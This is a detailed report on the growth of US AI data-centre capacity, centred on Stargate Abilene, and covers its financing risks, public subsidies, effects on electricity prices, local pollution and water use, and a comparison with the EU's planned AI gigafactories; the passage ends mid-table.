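Crusoe began putting up the first two buildings in September 2024. It didn't want to wait years for a full grid connection, so it ordered gas turbines derived from jet engines, which were available sooner than ordinary power-station turbines. The first Nvidia racks arrived in June 2025. From then on, Epoch AI dates the growth of the campus as follows:

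| Date | Buildings operating | IT power | H100-equivalents | Cumulative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 127,000 | $3.9 billion |
| 24 December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | 255,000 | $7.8 billion |
| 23 May 2026 (estimate) | 4 | 412 MW | 509,000 | $15.6 billion |
| 10 September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 764,000 | $23.4 billion |
| 1 November 2026 (estimate) | 8 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | $31.2 billion |

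*OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, by Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, describes the first stage as the quickest construction of its kind that Cleanview has measured. But during the first winter, trouble with power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time, according to reporting by The Information that Cleanview cites. Crusoe also missed its March 2026 target for finishing the third and fourth buildings.

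It is uncertain how late the third and fourth buildings were. Both looked complete in a satellite image of 24 March, but an image of roofs and chillers cannot show whether working chips are inside. In mid-April, Epoch AI still counted four buildings as operating. Then Oracle posted on 22 April that 200 megawatts were running, which is only two buildings' worth. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that it moved the operating date for the third and fourth buildings to late May, and for the last two from July to November. Even late May may be too early, since Cleanview, citing a Crusoe press release, says the third and fourth buildings were still not online in June.

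The date for the last two buildings is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimated it by observing that Building 8 in March looked like Building 3 the previous September, then adding the seven months it thought Building 3 had needed from that point. It now thinks Building 3 took about eight months, which would move the date for Building 8 to late November. All eight buildings are probably running by now, but Oracle has confirmed only six.

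The $31.2 billion is an estimate too. It matches Epoch AI's typical cost of $38 billion per gigawatt almost exactly, and Abilene is not a typical site. Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, told Stanford students that the company's data centres cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt without the chips, once he included the gas plants. Epoch AI allows $12 billion. If Lochmiller meant a gigawatt of IT power, the buildings and power plant at Abilene cost:

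0.824 GW × $19.2 billion ≈ $15.8 billion

This is close to the $15 billion that Crusoe and its partners raised, and it would bring the whole site to about $37 billion.

In March 2026, OpenAI gave up the 900-megawatt expansion next door, which Microsoft has since taken over. This was a good outcome for Crusoe, which replaced OpenAI with a richer customer within weeks.

Cleanview argues that the on-site power strategy has failed on speed as well as cost. Amazon started its Indiana campus for Anthropic at about the same time as Crusoe started Abilene. The Indiana campus used grid power and passed one gigawatt in March 2026, when Abilene had about a fifth of that. But Amazon has been building data centres for many years, and Crusoe had never built a large one. Cleanview also does not show that the gas plant caused the delay to Abilene's third and fourth buildings. Where a grid connection takes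 up to seven years, an expensive gas plant may still be faster.

### The other Stargate sites

Abilene is the only US Stargate site that Epoch AI lists as operating. The table shows each site's total facility power and its status as of April 2026 unless a later date is given.

| Site | Planned power | State of construction | Planned chip owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Six buildings delivered by September 2026, all eight probably operating | Oracle |
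| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Steel frames for three of ten buildings | Oracle |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Foundations | Oracle |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Steel frame and roof on the first building | SoftBank |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Foundations | Oracle |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Foundations | Oracle |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 GW | Some cleared land | SoftBank |

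About an eighth of the planned capacity is operating, assuming all of Abilene is. Construction has visibly started at sites planned to provide another 8.1 gigawatts, but less than that is actually being built, because most of these sites had only reached the foundations or the first building. The Lordstown site is mainly a server factory, and the town has banned future data centres.

A developer can truthfully call a data centre building "finished" most of a year before anyone trains a model in it, as the Shackelford County project shows. The developer, Vantage, promised to hand over the first building in late 2026, while a state filing gives February 2027 for the end of construction. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* adds six months for installing and testing the equipment, which puts the start of operation in August 2027. Epoch AI expects the tenth and last building in November 2028,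 at a total cost of $53 billion.

The New Mexico site has a more serious problem, because the state's Land Office blocked a pipeline meant to supply it with gas in March 2026. Environmental groups have also asked federal regulators for more time for public comment, which Cleanview thinks could delay the project by years if granted.

OpenAI regards this capacity as its main advantage over Anthropic. Denise Dresser, its chief operating officer, told staff in a 2026 memo that the company had seen the need for computing power earlier and acted on it faster. That advantage depends on the sites opening on time and on OpenAI being able to pay for them.

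### The risk that the money runs short

OpenAI's annualised revenue (monthly revenue multiplied by twelve) was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that it had barely changed in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), although OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing". Two months is a short time, and third-quarter revenue was almost three times that of a year earlier. But The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) put the adjusted operating loss for the same quarter at $10.9 billion, so OpenAI spent more than two dollars for every dollar it earned.

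OpenAI has made commitments sized for a much larger company. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $26 billion per gigawatt, the servers and networks for the seven Stargate sites would cost about $180 billion. If the equipment lasts six years, whoever owns it has to recover about $30 billion a year from OpenAI, before buildings, electricity, interest or profit. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years, starting in 2027. If that contract still stands, it averages about $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's current annualised revenue.

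Oracle is the most exposed of the large companies because it has to buy the chips before OpenAI pays to use them. In June 2026 the credit-rating agency S&P Global downgraded Oracle to one notch above junk, the grade at which many cautious investors stop lending. Moody's rated it one notch higher, with a negative outlook. The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* reported a broader Moody's warning that spending plans could "threaten credit quality" at Oracle, the cloud company CoreWeave and the four big spenders, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Moody's estimated the six companies' direct debt at about $460 billion, but did not doubt the four big spenders' investment-grade ratings for now.

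On 28 October, Oracle tried to calm investors by saying that it expects positive free cash flow from the second half of its 2028 financial year and will limit additional financing to $20 billion before its 2030 financial year (罗, 2026, *Alphabet盘后跌超9% ，三季度营收利润不及预期，云收入同比增长103%*). Its shares rose by as much as 13%. But the limit is hard to reconcile with its construction plans. If Oracle still intends to own the hardware at the four unfinished sites in the table, the servers and networks there would cost about $130 billion at Epoch AI's prices. Money it has already raised, income from other customers and advance payments could cover part of this. If these and the new financing fall short, another company will have to buy the chips, or the sites will open later.

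Investors became more worried in the autumn. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% on 29 October, the day after it published its results. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, called this the worst trading day in the company's history. Amazon's shares fell about 7% after it published its results that evening. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a share index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Chip makers' shares fell further, with their main index losing a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). After another fall on 4 December, the Nasdaq stood at 24,187, close to its 5 November level.

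A fall in share prices makes it more expensive for companies to raise money by selling new shares, but it does not directly stop construction, since they keep the money from shares already sold. If Alphabet's shares are worth 13% less, it has to issue about 15% more of them to raise the same sum. Lenders tend to become cautious at the same time, which hurts Oracle and the specialist developers more than companies with large profits. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) described this as a widening financial divide. A financing shortfall would probably lead the weakest companies to delay or sell their projects, and the richest to buy some of them, rather than stop all building at once.

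### Why the companies keep building

The companies reply that they cannot build fast enough for the customers they already have. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were "gobbling it up" almost as fast. Hood said that Microsoft still had more demand than supply. Sales growth supports these claims. In the third quarter, revenue grew by 39% at Amazon's cloud business and 48% at Microsoft's Azure, while Google Cloud's more than doubled. These businesses are also profitable. Amazon's cloud unit made an operating profit of $17.8 billion in the quarter, although operating profit spreads the cost of new servers over several years, whereas free cash flow counts it immediately.

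They also point to their backlogs of contracts that customers have signed but not yet paid for. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* reports a backlog of $677 billion, 73% more than a year earlier. According to 鲍 in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, Amazon's cloud business has a backlog of $578 billion, which has at least doubled in a year.

Backlogs are good evidence that customers want computing power today, but weaker evidence that they will be able to pay for it in 2031. Some of the largest contracts come from AI developers that depend on investors to cover their losses. Anthropic's minimum commitment alone would make up about 7% of Microsoft's backlog. That backlog was also roughly flat from one quarter to the next, and Microsoft's new commercial bookings were 12% lower than a year earlier. One quarter proves little, since a few very large contracts can distort the comparison, but it is a reason not to assume that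 the 73% growth will continue.

The two sides therefore disagree less about demand in 2026 than about how long it will last. The builders need customers to keep paying for about six years per generation of chips, and much longer for the buildings. Jassy accepts that spreading the spending over 25 years would be easier, but says the opportunity is here now and "we can fund this plan". That is believable for Amazon, whose operations bring in $168 billion a year, but lenders can infer very little from it about a developer with one tenant.

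### Who would hold the losses

If OpenAI could no longer pay for Abilene, its shareholders, including SoftBank and Microsoft, would lose money first. Oracle would still own the chips and owe rent on the buildings, so it would need another customer quickly. If it couldn't find one at a similar price, Oracle's shareholders would take the loss, followed by its bondholders if it couldn't repay its debts. Crusoe, its investment partners and their lenders would lose money if Oracle stopped paying rent.

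The buildings and power supply would keep much of their value as long as other companies wanted them. Microsoft's quick takeover of the Abilene expansion is some evidence that they would, but capacity was scarce at the time. OpenAI is most likely to fail to pay when demand for AI is disappointing generally, and fewer companies would then be looking for space. The chips would lose value faster. By EuroHPC's scores, one Nvidia Rubin chip already performs about as well as two GB200s, the type in the first Abilene building, so an owner who had to rent out old chips in 2028 would be competing with much better ones.

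Meta could leave its Louisiana site at the end of a lease term. The investors would then own a very large, specialised building in a rural area, and would depend on Meta's guarantee to cover part of the loss. When the big companies own their data centres, their shareholders bear nearly all of the risk. Many of these shareholders are ordinary people who never chose to invest in AI, because their pension savings are in index funds and these companies make up a large part of those funds.

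Electricity customers could also lose money, even though they did not invest in the projects. If a utility builds power lines or power stations for a data centre that closes early, its remaining customers may have to pay for them, depending on the terms state regulators have set.

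## What do US governments give these projects, and what does the public pay?

Large US data centres can get faster federal permits, sites on federal land and exemptions from state and local taxes. The public pays through lost tax revenue and, in some regions, higher electricity bills. None of the main forms of support requires a company to test its AI models for dangerous capabilities, protect those models from theft or share computing time with the public.

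### Federal permits and land

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. It covers any AI data centre that adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand, as well as many of the power plants, transmission lines and chip factories that serve such sites.

The order directs the Commerce Secretary to offer qualifying projects financial support, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and off-take agreements, but it provides no money. It also directs agencies to find or create exemptions from environmental review. Federal funding can normally trigger such a review, but agencies are to presume that funding below half of a project's cost does not. A company could therefore borrow 49% of the cost from the government without the loan itself triggering a review. State and local permits still apply, and a data centre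 on private land may need few federal permits, so the order probably helps power lines and pipelines more than the data centres themselves.

The offer of land has gone further. The Department of Energy identified 16 possible sites in April 2025 and then chose four: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. By late July 2026 it had announced companies for two of them:

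- **Paducah:** The investment firm Brookfield will develop a 1.8-gigawatt campus, and NextEra Energy plans 2 gigawatts of gas power and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the private investment at more than $100 billion and completion in 2031. Kentucky's utility regulator must still approve the power agreement.
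- **Savannah River:** The engineering company Amentum won the right to negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt data centre with about 2 gigawatts of its own power. According to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026), which ran the competition, this is not a final award.

These sites come with useful infrastructure. Paducah, for example, already has transmission lines, water and fibre connections, which can save a developer years. The department did not give the rent in either announcement, so it is unclear whether the land is also cheap.

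### Connecting very large loads to the grid

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates electricity transmission between states. In October 2025 Chris Wright, the energy secretary, told it to consider national rules for connecting loads above 20 megawatts. His questions included whether flexible users should get faster connection studies and whether large users should pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need. In July 2026 FERC's page on the rulemaking still listed it at the earliest stage.

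On 18 June 2026, FERC told the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify their rules for large loads or change them. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reported that this fell short of what the administration wanted. The orders did not themselves change any operator's rules, as the law firm Foley & Lardner noted in *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*.

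The most important case is PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid and electricity markets for 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC. PJM expected peak demand to rise by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 gigawatts, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). FERC (2026) later gave PJM until 16 November to respond. On that day PJM proposed to study large loads and new power plants in a single one-year review, as Howland (2026) reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. FERC usually takes at least two months over such a proposal, so it is unlikely to decide before January 2027.

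### State and local tax exemptions

More than 30 states exempt data centre equipment from sales tax. Because the chips and servers are expensive and need replacing every few years, these exemptions can be worth far more than similar ones for a factory. Local governments often also reduce property tax, typically for ten years or more.

Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, requires a company to invest at least $150 million and, in most places, create 50 jobs. The legislature's audit body, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), examined the exemption in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024). It found that companies saved $928 million in the 2023 financial year, and that the industry supported about 74,000 jobs in the state:

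$928 million ÷ 74,000 jobs ≈ $12,500 per job per year

This way of counting makes the exemption look best, because the 74,000 jobs include those in construction, at suppliers and at local shops. A typical data centre has only about 50 permanent workers. The calculation also assumes that none of the jobs would exist without the exemption.

The cost per permanent job at one site can be much higher. Paducah expects 600. Kentucky has a 6% sales tax and exempts equipment at qualifying data centres. Suppose the campus qualifies, its 1.8 gigawatts is total facility power, and servers and networks cost Epoch AI's typical $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power:

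1.8 GW ÷ 1.4 × $26 billion ≈ $33 billion of equipment

6% of $33 billion ≈ $2 billion of sales tax

$2 billion ÷ 600 ≈ $3.3 million per permanent job

That covers only the first set of chips. The announced investment is also about twice what Epoch AI's typical costs imply, so the true figure could be higher. But Kentucky would lose nothing if the campus would otherwise have gone to another state.

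The strongest argument for the exemptions is that they attract investment a state would otherwise not get. JLARC estimated in 2019 that 90% of the data centre investment by companies using Virginia's exemption would not have come without it, but also found that the exemption does not pay for itself in tax revenue. An exemption that benefits one state can still be a poor deal for the country, because much of the investment would otherwise have gone to another state. When most states offer exemptions, they give up revenue largely to offset each other's offers.

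### How a data centre can raise other people's bills

First, the public can pay part of the cost of new power lines and substations. Transmission customers in an area share these costs roughly according to their peak demand, and a new data centre pays the average rate even if it caused above-average costs.

The Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *OPC asks federal regulators to expand and clarify 'show cause' order* gives a hypothetical example from PJM. A 200-megawatt data centre needs $232 million of grid work, which costs customers $36 million in the first year. The data centre pays $21 million of this, and other customers pay the remaining $15 million, or 42%.

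The office represents households, and it chose the example to show a cost shift. By the same arithmetic, other customers' bills would fall if the data centre still paid about $21 million a year but needed less than about $135 million of grid work, because its payments would exceed the cost it caused.

The second way is through the capacity market. PJM holds auctions, normally three years ahead, in which power plant owners commit to having their plants available in a given year. All the winners receive the same price, so when extra demand raises that price, existing customers pay more too. Suppose a region needs 100 units of capacity at $50 each, and a data centre then adds five units of demand, which pushes the price to $150. The existing customers' cost rises from $5,000 to $15,000 even though they use no more electricity.

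PJM's price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for 2024/25 to $269.92 the next year, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), published by New Jersey's utility regulator. PJM's independent market monitor, the company Monitoring Analytics, has estimated how much of the cost is due to data centres:

| Year of supply (June to May) | Price per MW per day | Cost due to data centres | Share of auction total |
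|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | about $9.3 billion | about 64% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $6.3 billion | 38% |

The first row is what remains of the monitor's total for all four auctions ($29.4 billion out of $63.6 billion), which Utility Dive reported in July 2026. The second converts a figure in Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026), which says data centres raised the auction's revenues by 82.1%. That increase is equivalent to a 45% share of the total, and news reports can easily confuse the two percentages.

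Temporary price caps held down prices in the last three auctions, so the falling share does not mean that the problem is going away. In the July 2026 auction, prices hit the cap and PJM's shortfall of reserve capacity grew (Howland, 2026).

The $6.3 billion is about $94 per year for each of PJM's 67 million residents. Households will pay less on average, because businesses and data centres pay part of it. According to Power Magazine, the auction total also overstates what customers pay, because some utilities own power plants or have separate contracts. Capacity made up only about 16% of PJM's wholesale costs in 2025. The monitor attributed 9% of the $56.7 billion in total wholesale costs so far in 2026 to data centres, according to Howland's *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (August 2026).

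The research firm SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the electricity and data centre industries, blames PJM more than it blames the data centres. *Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Ontiveros, 2026) estimates that errors in PJM's planning model will have cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Both explanations can be true, because errors in the model cost customers more when supply is short. Adding the $12 billion to the monitor's estimates would probably count some money twice.

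### Paying for data centres that never arrive

The third way is through stranded costs, which are the costs of equipment a utility built for a customer who never came or left early. In the Maryland example, if the grid work goes ahead but the data centre doesn't open, other customers pay the full $36 million a year instead of $15 million.

PJM's customers already pay for data centres that don't exist yet. Utility Dive reported that of the $6.5 billion the monitor attributed to data centres in the December 2025 auction, about $6.2 billion was for ones not yet built. This is partly unavoidable, since PJM has to buy capacity before it is needed. But if the forecasts are too high, customers pay for capacity they don't need and don't get the money back.

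The forecasts seem to have been too high. PJM planned an extra "backstop" purchase of 6,800 megawatts, mainly to serve data centres. After utilities lowered their forecasts, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said the purchase could shrink to as little as 630 megawatts, according to *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). *Midterms provide clarity on data center development* (Howland, 2026) reports that James Burke, chief executive of the power company Vistra, blamed "speculation from developers" for inflated requests for power across the country. Developers often ask several utilities to power a single project, since a request costs little compared with the value of getting power early.

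In November 2026, consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast. They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

### When large loads lower bills

New demand can also make electricity cheaper. Much of a grid's cost is fixed, so if the grid has spare capacity, a new customer shares that cost without adding much to it.

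Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group found in *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* (2025) that states where electricity use grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 tended to see average prices fall, after inflation. But much of this growth came before the shortage that now drives PJM's prices, and often on grids with spare capacity. A state's average price can also fall while households pay more, if industrial customers get lower rates.

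JLARC's study of Virginia similarly found that data centres were paying their full share of costs under the rates then in force. But it estimated that by 2040 rapid growth could add $14–37 a month, before inflation, to a typical household's bill at Dominion, the state's largest utility. These findings are compatible with the monitor's. Data centres tend to lower bills where the grid has spare capacity and they stay for many years, but to raise them where the utility has to build a lot or supply is already short.

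### Which remedies bind

Separate tariffs for large loads are the strongest protection now in use. A tariff is a utility's official list of prices and conditions, which customers must follow once a regulator approves it. In July 2025 Ohio's regulator approved one for the utility AEP Ohio. For up to 12 years, a new data centre larger than 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85% of the capacity it requested, even if it uses less. A company that reserves 1,000 megawatts and uses 300 pays for 850. The company must also show that it can afford this, and pay a fee if it leaves early.

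After the tariff took effect, requests to AEP Ohio fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Such a large drop suggests that many of the missing projects were speculative, though some may have been real and moved elsewhere. The tariff protects other customers from paying for unused local power lines, but not from higher capacity prices, because PJM sets those for the whole region.

FERC wants something similar for the regional grid. Large users would sign cost-recovery agreements that commit them to a minimum payment and require financial security, according to the law firm White & Case. The agreements will not bind anyone until FERC approves the detailed rules. The Maryland office objects that FERC is relying on states to protect households even though states cannot change the federally approved rules for dividing transmission costs. PJM's backstop plan also depends on state protection, according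 to Howland (2026), in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*. If the Maryland office is right, that plan has the same weakness.

On 4 March 2026 Google, Meta, Microsoft and others pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price rises caused by their data centres. The pledge is voluntary, and households cannot enforce it. Joseph Bowring, president of Monitoring Analytics, said that the companies cannot keep it under PJM's current rules, because everyone buys capacity in the same auction. He wants data centres to contract for their own power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction with 15-year contracts. Either change would make the pledge binding and make the companies bear the risk that their forecasts are wrong.

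PJM proposed a different approach that would let it cut power to large users that had not brought new generation to match their demand. FERC rejected most of the plan in October 2026, saying it intruded on states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

A data centre can also build its own gas plant. This keeps most of its demand out of the capacity market if it doesn't rely on the grid for backup. But the data centre still competes with other customers for gas and turbines, and the pollution moves next to the site.

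### Air pollution in Memphis

xAI opened its Colossus data centre in south Memphis in 2024, before the grid could supply all the power it needed. It brought in gas turbines and ran them without an air permit. The county health department accepted that they were temporary machines, which it said needed no permit if they stayed for less than a year.

In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group, used aerial photographs to count 35 turbines, which had a combined capacity of about 420 megawatts. Thermal images showed that 33 were hot, which suggests they were running. In July 2025 the county gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines, with limits on their emissions. By then people had been living near unpermitted turbines for about a year.

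Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form ozone. It is hard to say how much harm these turbines did. Air tests that the city commissioned in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but they did not cover ozone. The company began running the turbines before the public process that could have limited their emissions.

### Water in The Dalles

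Google's data centres in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, used about 355 million gallons (1.3 billion litres) of water in 2021. This was more than a quarter of the city's total and nearly three times what the data centres had used five years earlier. Residents learned the figures only after a legal dispute involving a newspaper.

Google had agreed to pay $28.5 million for improvements to the water system in The Dalles, so local customers did not have to pay the whole cost of the growth. The Dalles is unusual because it is a small city with several large data centres. A campus with air-cooled chillers would use far less water.

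### What governments do not ask in return

The conditions attached to this support concern money, jobs, electricity and the site. Virginia requires investment and jobs. The Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* lists technological readiness, finances and permitting plans as criteria for judging the Paducah bids. Amentum's lease at Savannah River, a nuclear-weapons site, would need safety and security evaluations, but NNSA has not announced any requirement to test the models trained there.

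Trump's order on permits sets no conditions on AI safety, model security or public access, though national security is one of several grounds on which a project can qualify for help. The order also revoked a January 2025 order by President Joe Biden that would have required companies on federal sites to follow security standards and help assess the national-security risks of models developed there. The government could therefore set such conditions, at least on land it owns.

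Conditions attached to tax exemptions might not achieve much at present. If Paducah received the full sales-tax exemption in the example above, the exemption would be worth about 4% of the cost of the equipment and buildings at Epoch AI's prices. A company that disliked the conditions could give up the exemption or build in another state. Offering quick access to power would give governments more leverage, because developers will pay a great deal to open a year earlier. In the EU, by contrast, public buyers receive computing time for their money.

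## How does the planned capacity compare?

At full size, the EU's seven gigafactories must have at least 600,000 H100-equivalents between them. Each of the five largest American sites already has more than that. The gap in electrical power is much smaller. The seven sites must support at least 930 megawatts in total, more than Stargate Abilene has and about three quarters of what the largest American site has. The EU figures are legal minimums for 2028 or 2029, while the American figures are estimates of what is running now.

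### Computing power

The EU totals follow from the minimums that EuroHPC JU has set for the four medium and three large sites:

Phase 1: 4 × 25,000 + 3 × 40,000 = 220,000 H100-equivalents

Phase 2: 4 × 75,000 + 3 × 100,000 = 600,000 H100-equivalents

Phase 2 power: 4 × 120 MW + 3 × 150 MW = 930 MW

The American figures are Epoch AI's estimates from late November 2026. SpaceXAI, which owns the largest site, is the successor to Musk's xAI.

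| Site | Chip owner | H100-equivalents | IT power | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 1,240 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 790 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW | 1,210 |
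| Seven gigafactories, Phase 1 minimum | Consortia | 220,000 | 120–270 MW (indicative) | 810–1,830 |
| Seven gigafactories, Phase 2 minimum | Consortia | 600,000 | 930 MW | 650 |

Colossus 2 has about 2.5 times the computing power that the whole EU programme requires, and Abilene has 1.7 times. Counting only the six buildings that Oracle has confirmed, Abilene still has about 764,000 H100-equivalents.

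The EU and American figures are in different units, and the size of the correction depends on which chips the consortia buy. If all seven sites used GB200s, the EU minimum of 600,000 on EuroHPC JU's scale would be about 440,000 on Epoch AI's. With the newer GB300, it would be about 330,000, because EuroHPC JU gives that chip extra credit for four-bit arithmetic, although its eight-bit speed is the same as the GB200's. With Nvidia's Rubin chips, the minimum would instead rise to about 730,000. According to Nvidia's specifications, a Rubin chip is equivalent to about 8.8 H100s in eight-bit arithmetic, more than EuroHPC JU's score of 7.26. Sites that open in 2028 will probably use Rubin chips or something later. Even with Rubin chips, the minimum for all seven sites combined would be slightly below the capacity of the smallest of the five American sites in the table.

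### Why the power gap is smaller

EuroHPC JU's two minimums do not match each other. Together they imply about 650 H100-equivalents per megawatt, roughly half of what Abilene achieves. Even Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, which describes an older Memphis site that still uses many H100s, gives 276,000 H100-equivalents on 340 megawatts, or about 810 per megawatt. A consortium that filled the required power capacity with modern chips would therefore go well past the required computing power. At Abilene's density:

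930 MW × 1,237 H100-equivalents per MW ≈ 1.15 million H100-equivalents

Rubin chips would raise the total. At the density of Microsoft's planned expansion at Abilene, about 2,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, 930 megawatts would hold about 2 million. The indicative power figures for Phase 1 also imply denser hardware than the Phase 2 minimums. A medium site is expected to need 15–30 megawatts for 25,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, three times as many would need 45–90 megawatts, but the Phase 2 minimum is 120.

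The higher totals are uncertain for several reasons. Bidders may propose a lower IT load if they can justify it, and buying efficient chips would be a good justification. Based on Epoch AI's figures for the Abilene expansion, enough Rubin chips to reach 600,000 on EuroHPC JU's scale would need only about 330 megawatts across all seven sites.

The 930 megawatts may also support less computing than the figure suggests. If EuroHPC JU's broad definition of IT load includes cooling, about 660 megawatts might be left for computing equipment. That would be enough for some 820,000 H100-equivalents at Abilene's density. It would then be fairer to compare the 930 megawatts with the total facility power of the American sites, which is about 1,180 megawatts at Abilene.

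At Epoch AI's typical cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, 930 megawatts of data centre capacity would cost about $35 billion, close to the €30 billion that politicians quote for the EU programme. If the programme raised all of that money, it could plausibly match Abilene's current capacity. But two thirds of it is private investment that nobody has promised, and consortia get no extra EU money for building beyond a certain size.

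New Carlisle has about a quarter more electrical power than Abilene but a fifth less computing power, because Amazon fills its sites with its own Trainium chips. Computing power is the better measure of what a site can do this year. The substation and cooling system will outlast several generations of chips, so electrical power is a better measure of what the site could do after its owner replaces the chips.

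### How Epoch AI estimates capacity

Few American operators publish the capacity of each site, so most of these figures come from outside researchers. Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, company announcements and social media, and sometimes discovers one while studying another nearby. It then checks satellite images for cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Permits provide some of the missing details. Sites with diesel generators or gas turbines normally need an air-quality permit, and the application may give the number and size of the machines and include blueprints of the buildings.

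The more reliable way to calculate a site's power starts from the chips:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The last factor allows for networking and other equipment outside the servers. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* applies it to a SpaceX stock-market filing that reported about 110,000 GB200 chips and 210 megawatts of "compute power" for the first part of the site. Epoch AI interprets the 210 megawatts as covering only the servers, so applying the factor gives 239 megawatts of IT power.

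Companies rarely disclose that much. Otherwise the calculation starts from the cooling equipment:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Epoch AI estimates the capacity of a cooling unit with a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. At a Google building in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit for the building implied almost exactly the same number. Epoch AI then converts power to computing power by assuming that the site holds whatever chips its owner was buying about three months earlier. The computing power estimate is therefore subject to errors in both that assumption and the power estimate.

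Epoch AI's estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, about 80% of the time, so a site listed at 1,000 megawatts is probably between about 710 and 1,400 megawatts. Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. When Epoch AI mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, its model estimated 1,500 megawatts, which was far too much for a building of that size.

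Outsiders can check only some of this work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images. SemiAnalysis does not publish its rival model, which also uses satellite images.

Wrong dates have distorted capacity estimates at least as much as wrong power figures. In April 2026, Epoch AI moved its start dates for Abilene's third and fourth buildings later, which halved its estimate of the site's current computing power from about 509,000 H100-equivalents to 255,000. Its power estimates for each building had been about right. In the same month, it lowered its estimate of the planned final size of Meta's Prometheus from 1.2 million H100-equivalents to 1.0 million, after an industry expert told it that some of the buildings did not contain the AI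 hardware it had assumed.

Estimates also go up, so any ranking of these sites needs a date. On 6 November, Epoch AI still ranked New Carlisle first by power, with Colossus 2 second at 946 megawatts. By late November, it ranked Colossus 2 first at 1,246 megawatts.

Errors of this size would not overturn the main comparison. Abilene would fall below 600,000 only if Epoch AI had overestimated it by a factor of 1.7, and Colossus 2 only if the factor were 2.5. The comparison is less certain for Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta, which would fall below 600,000 if Epoch AI had overestimated them by a factor of about 1.3.

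### What will have changed when the gigafactories open

American computing capacity will keep growing while the European sites are built. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing power at a single site had doubled about every seven months since August 2024. The table lists some of the record holders and the sites that Epoch AI expected to take the record next.

| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents |
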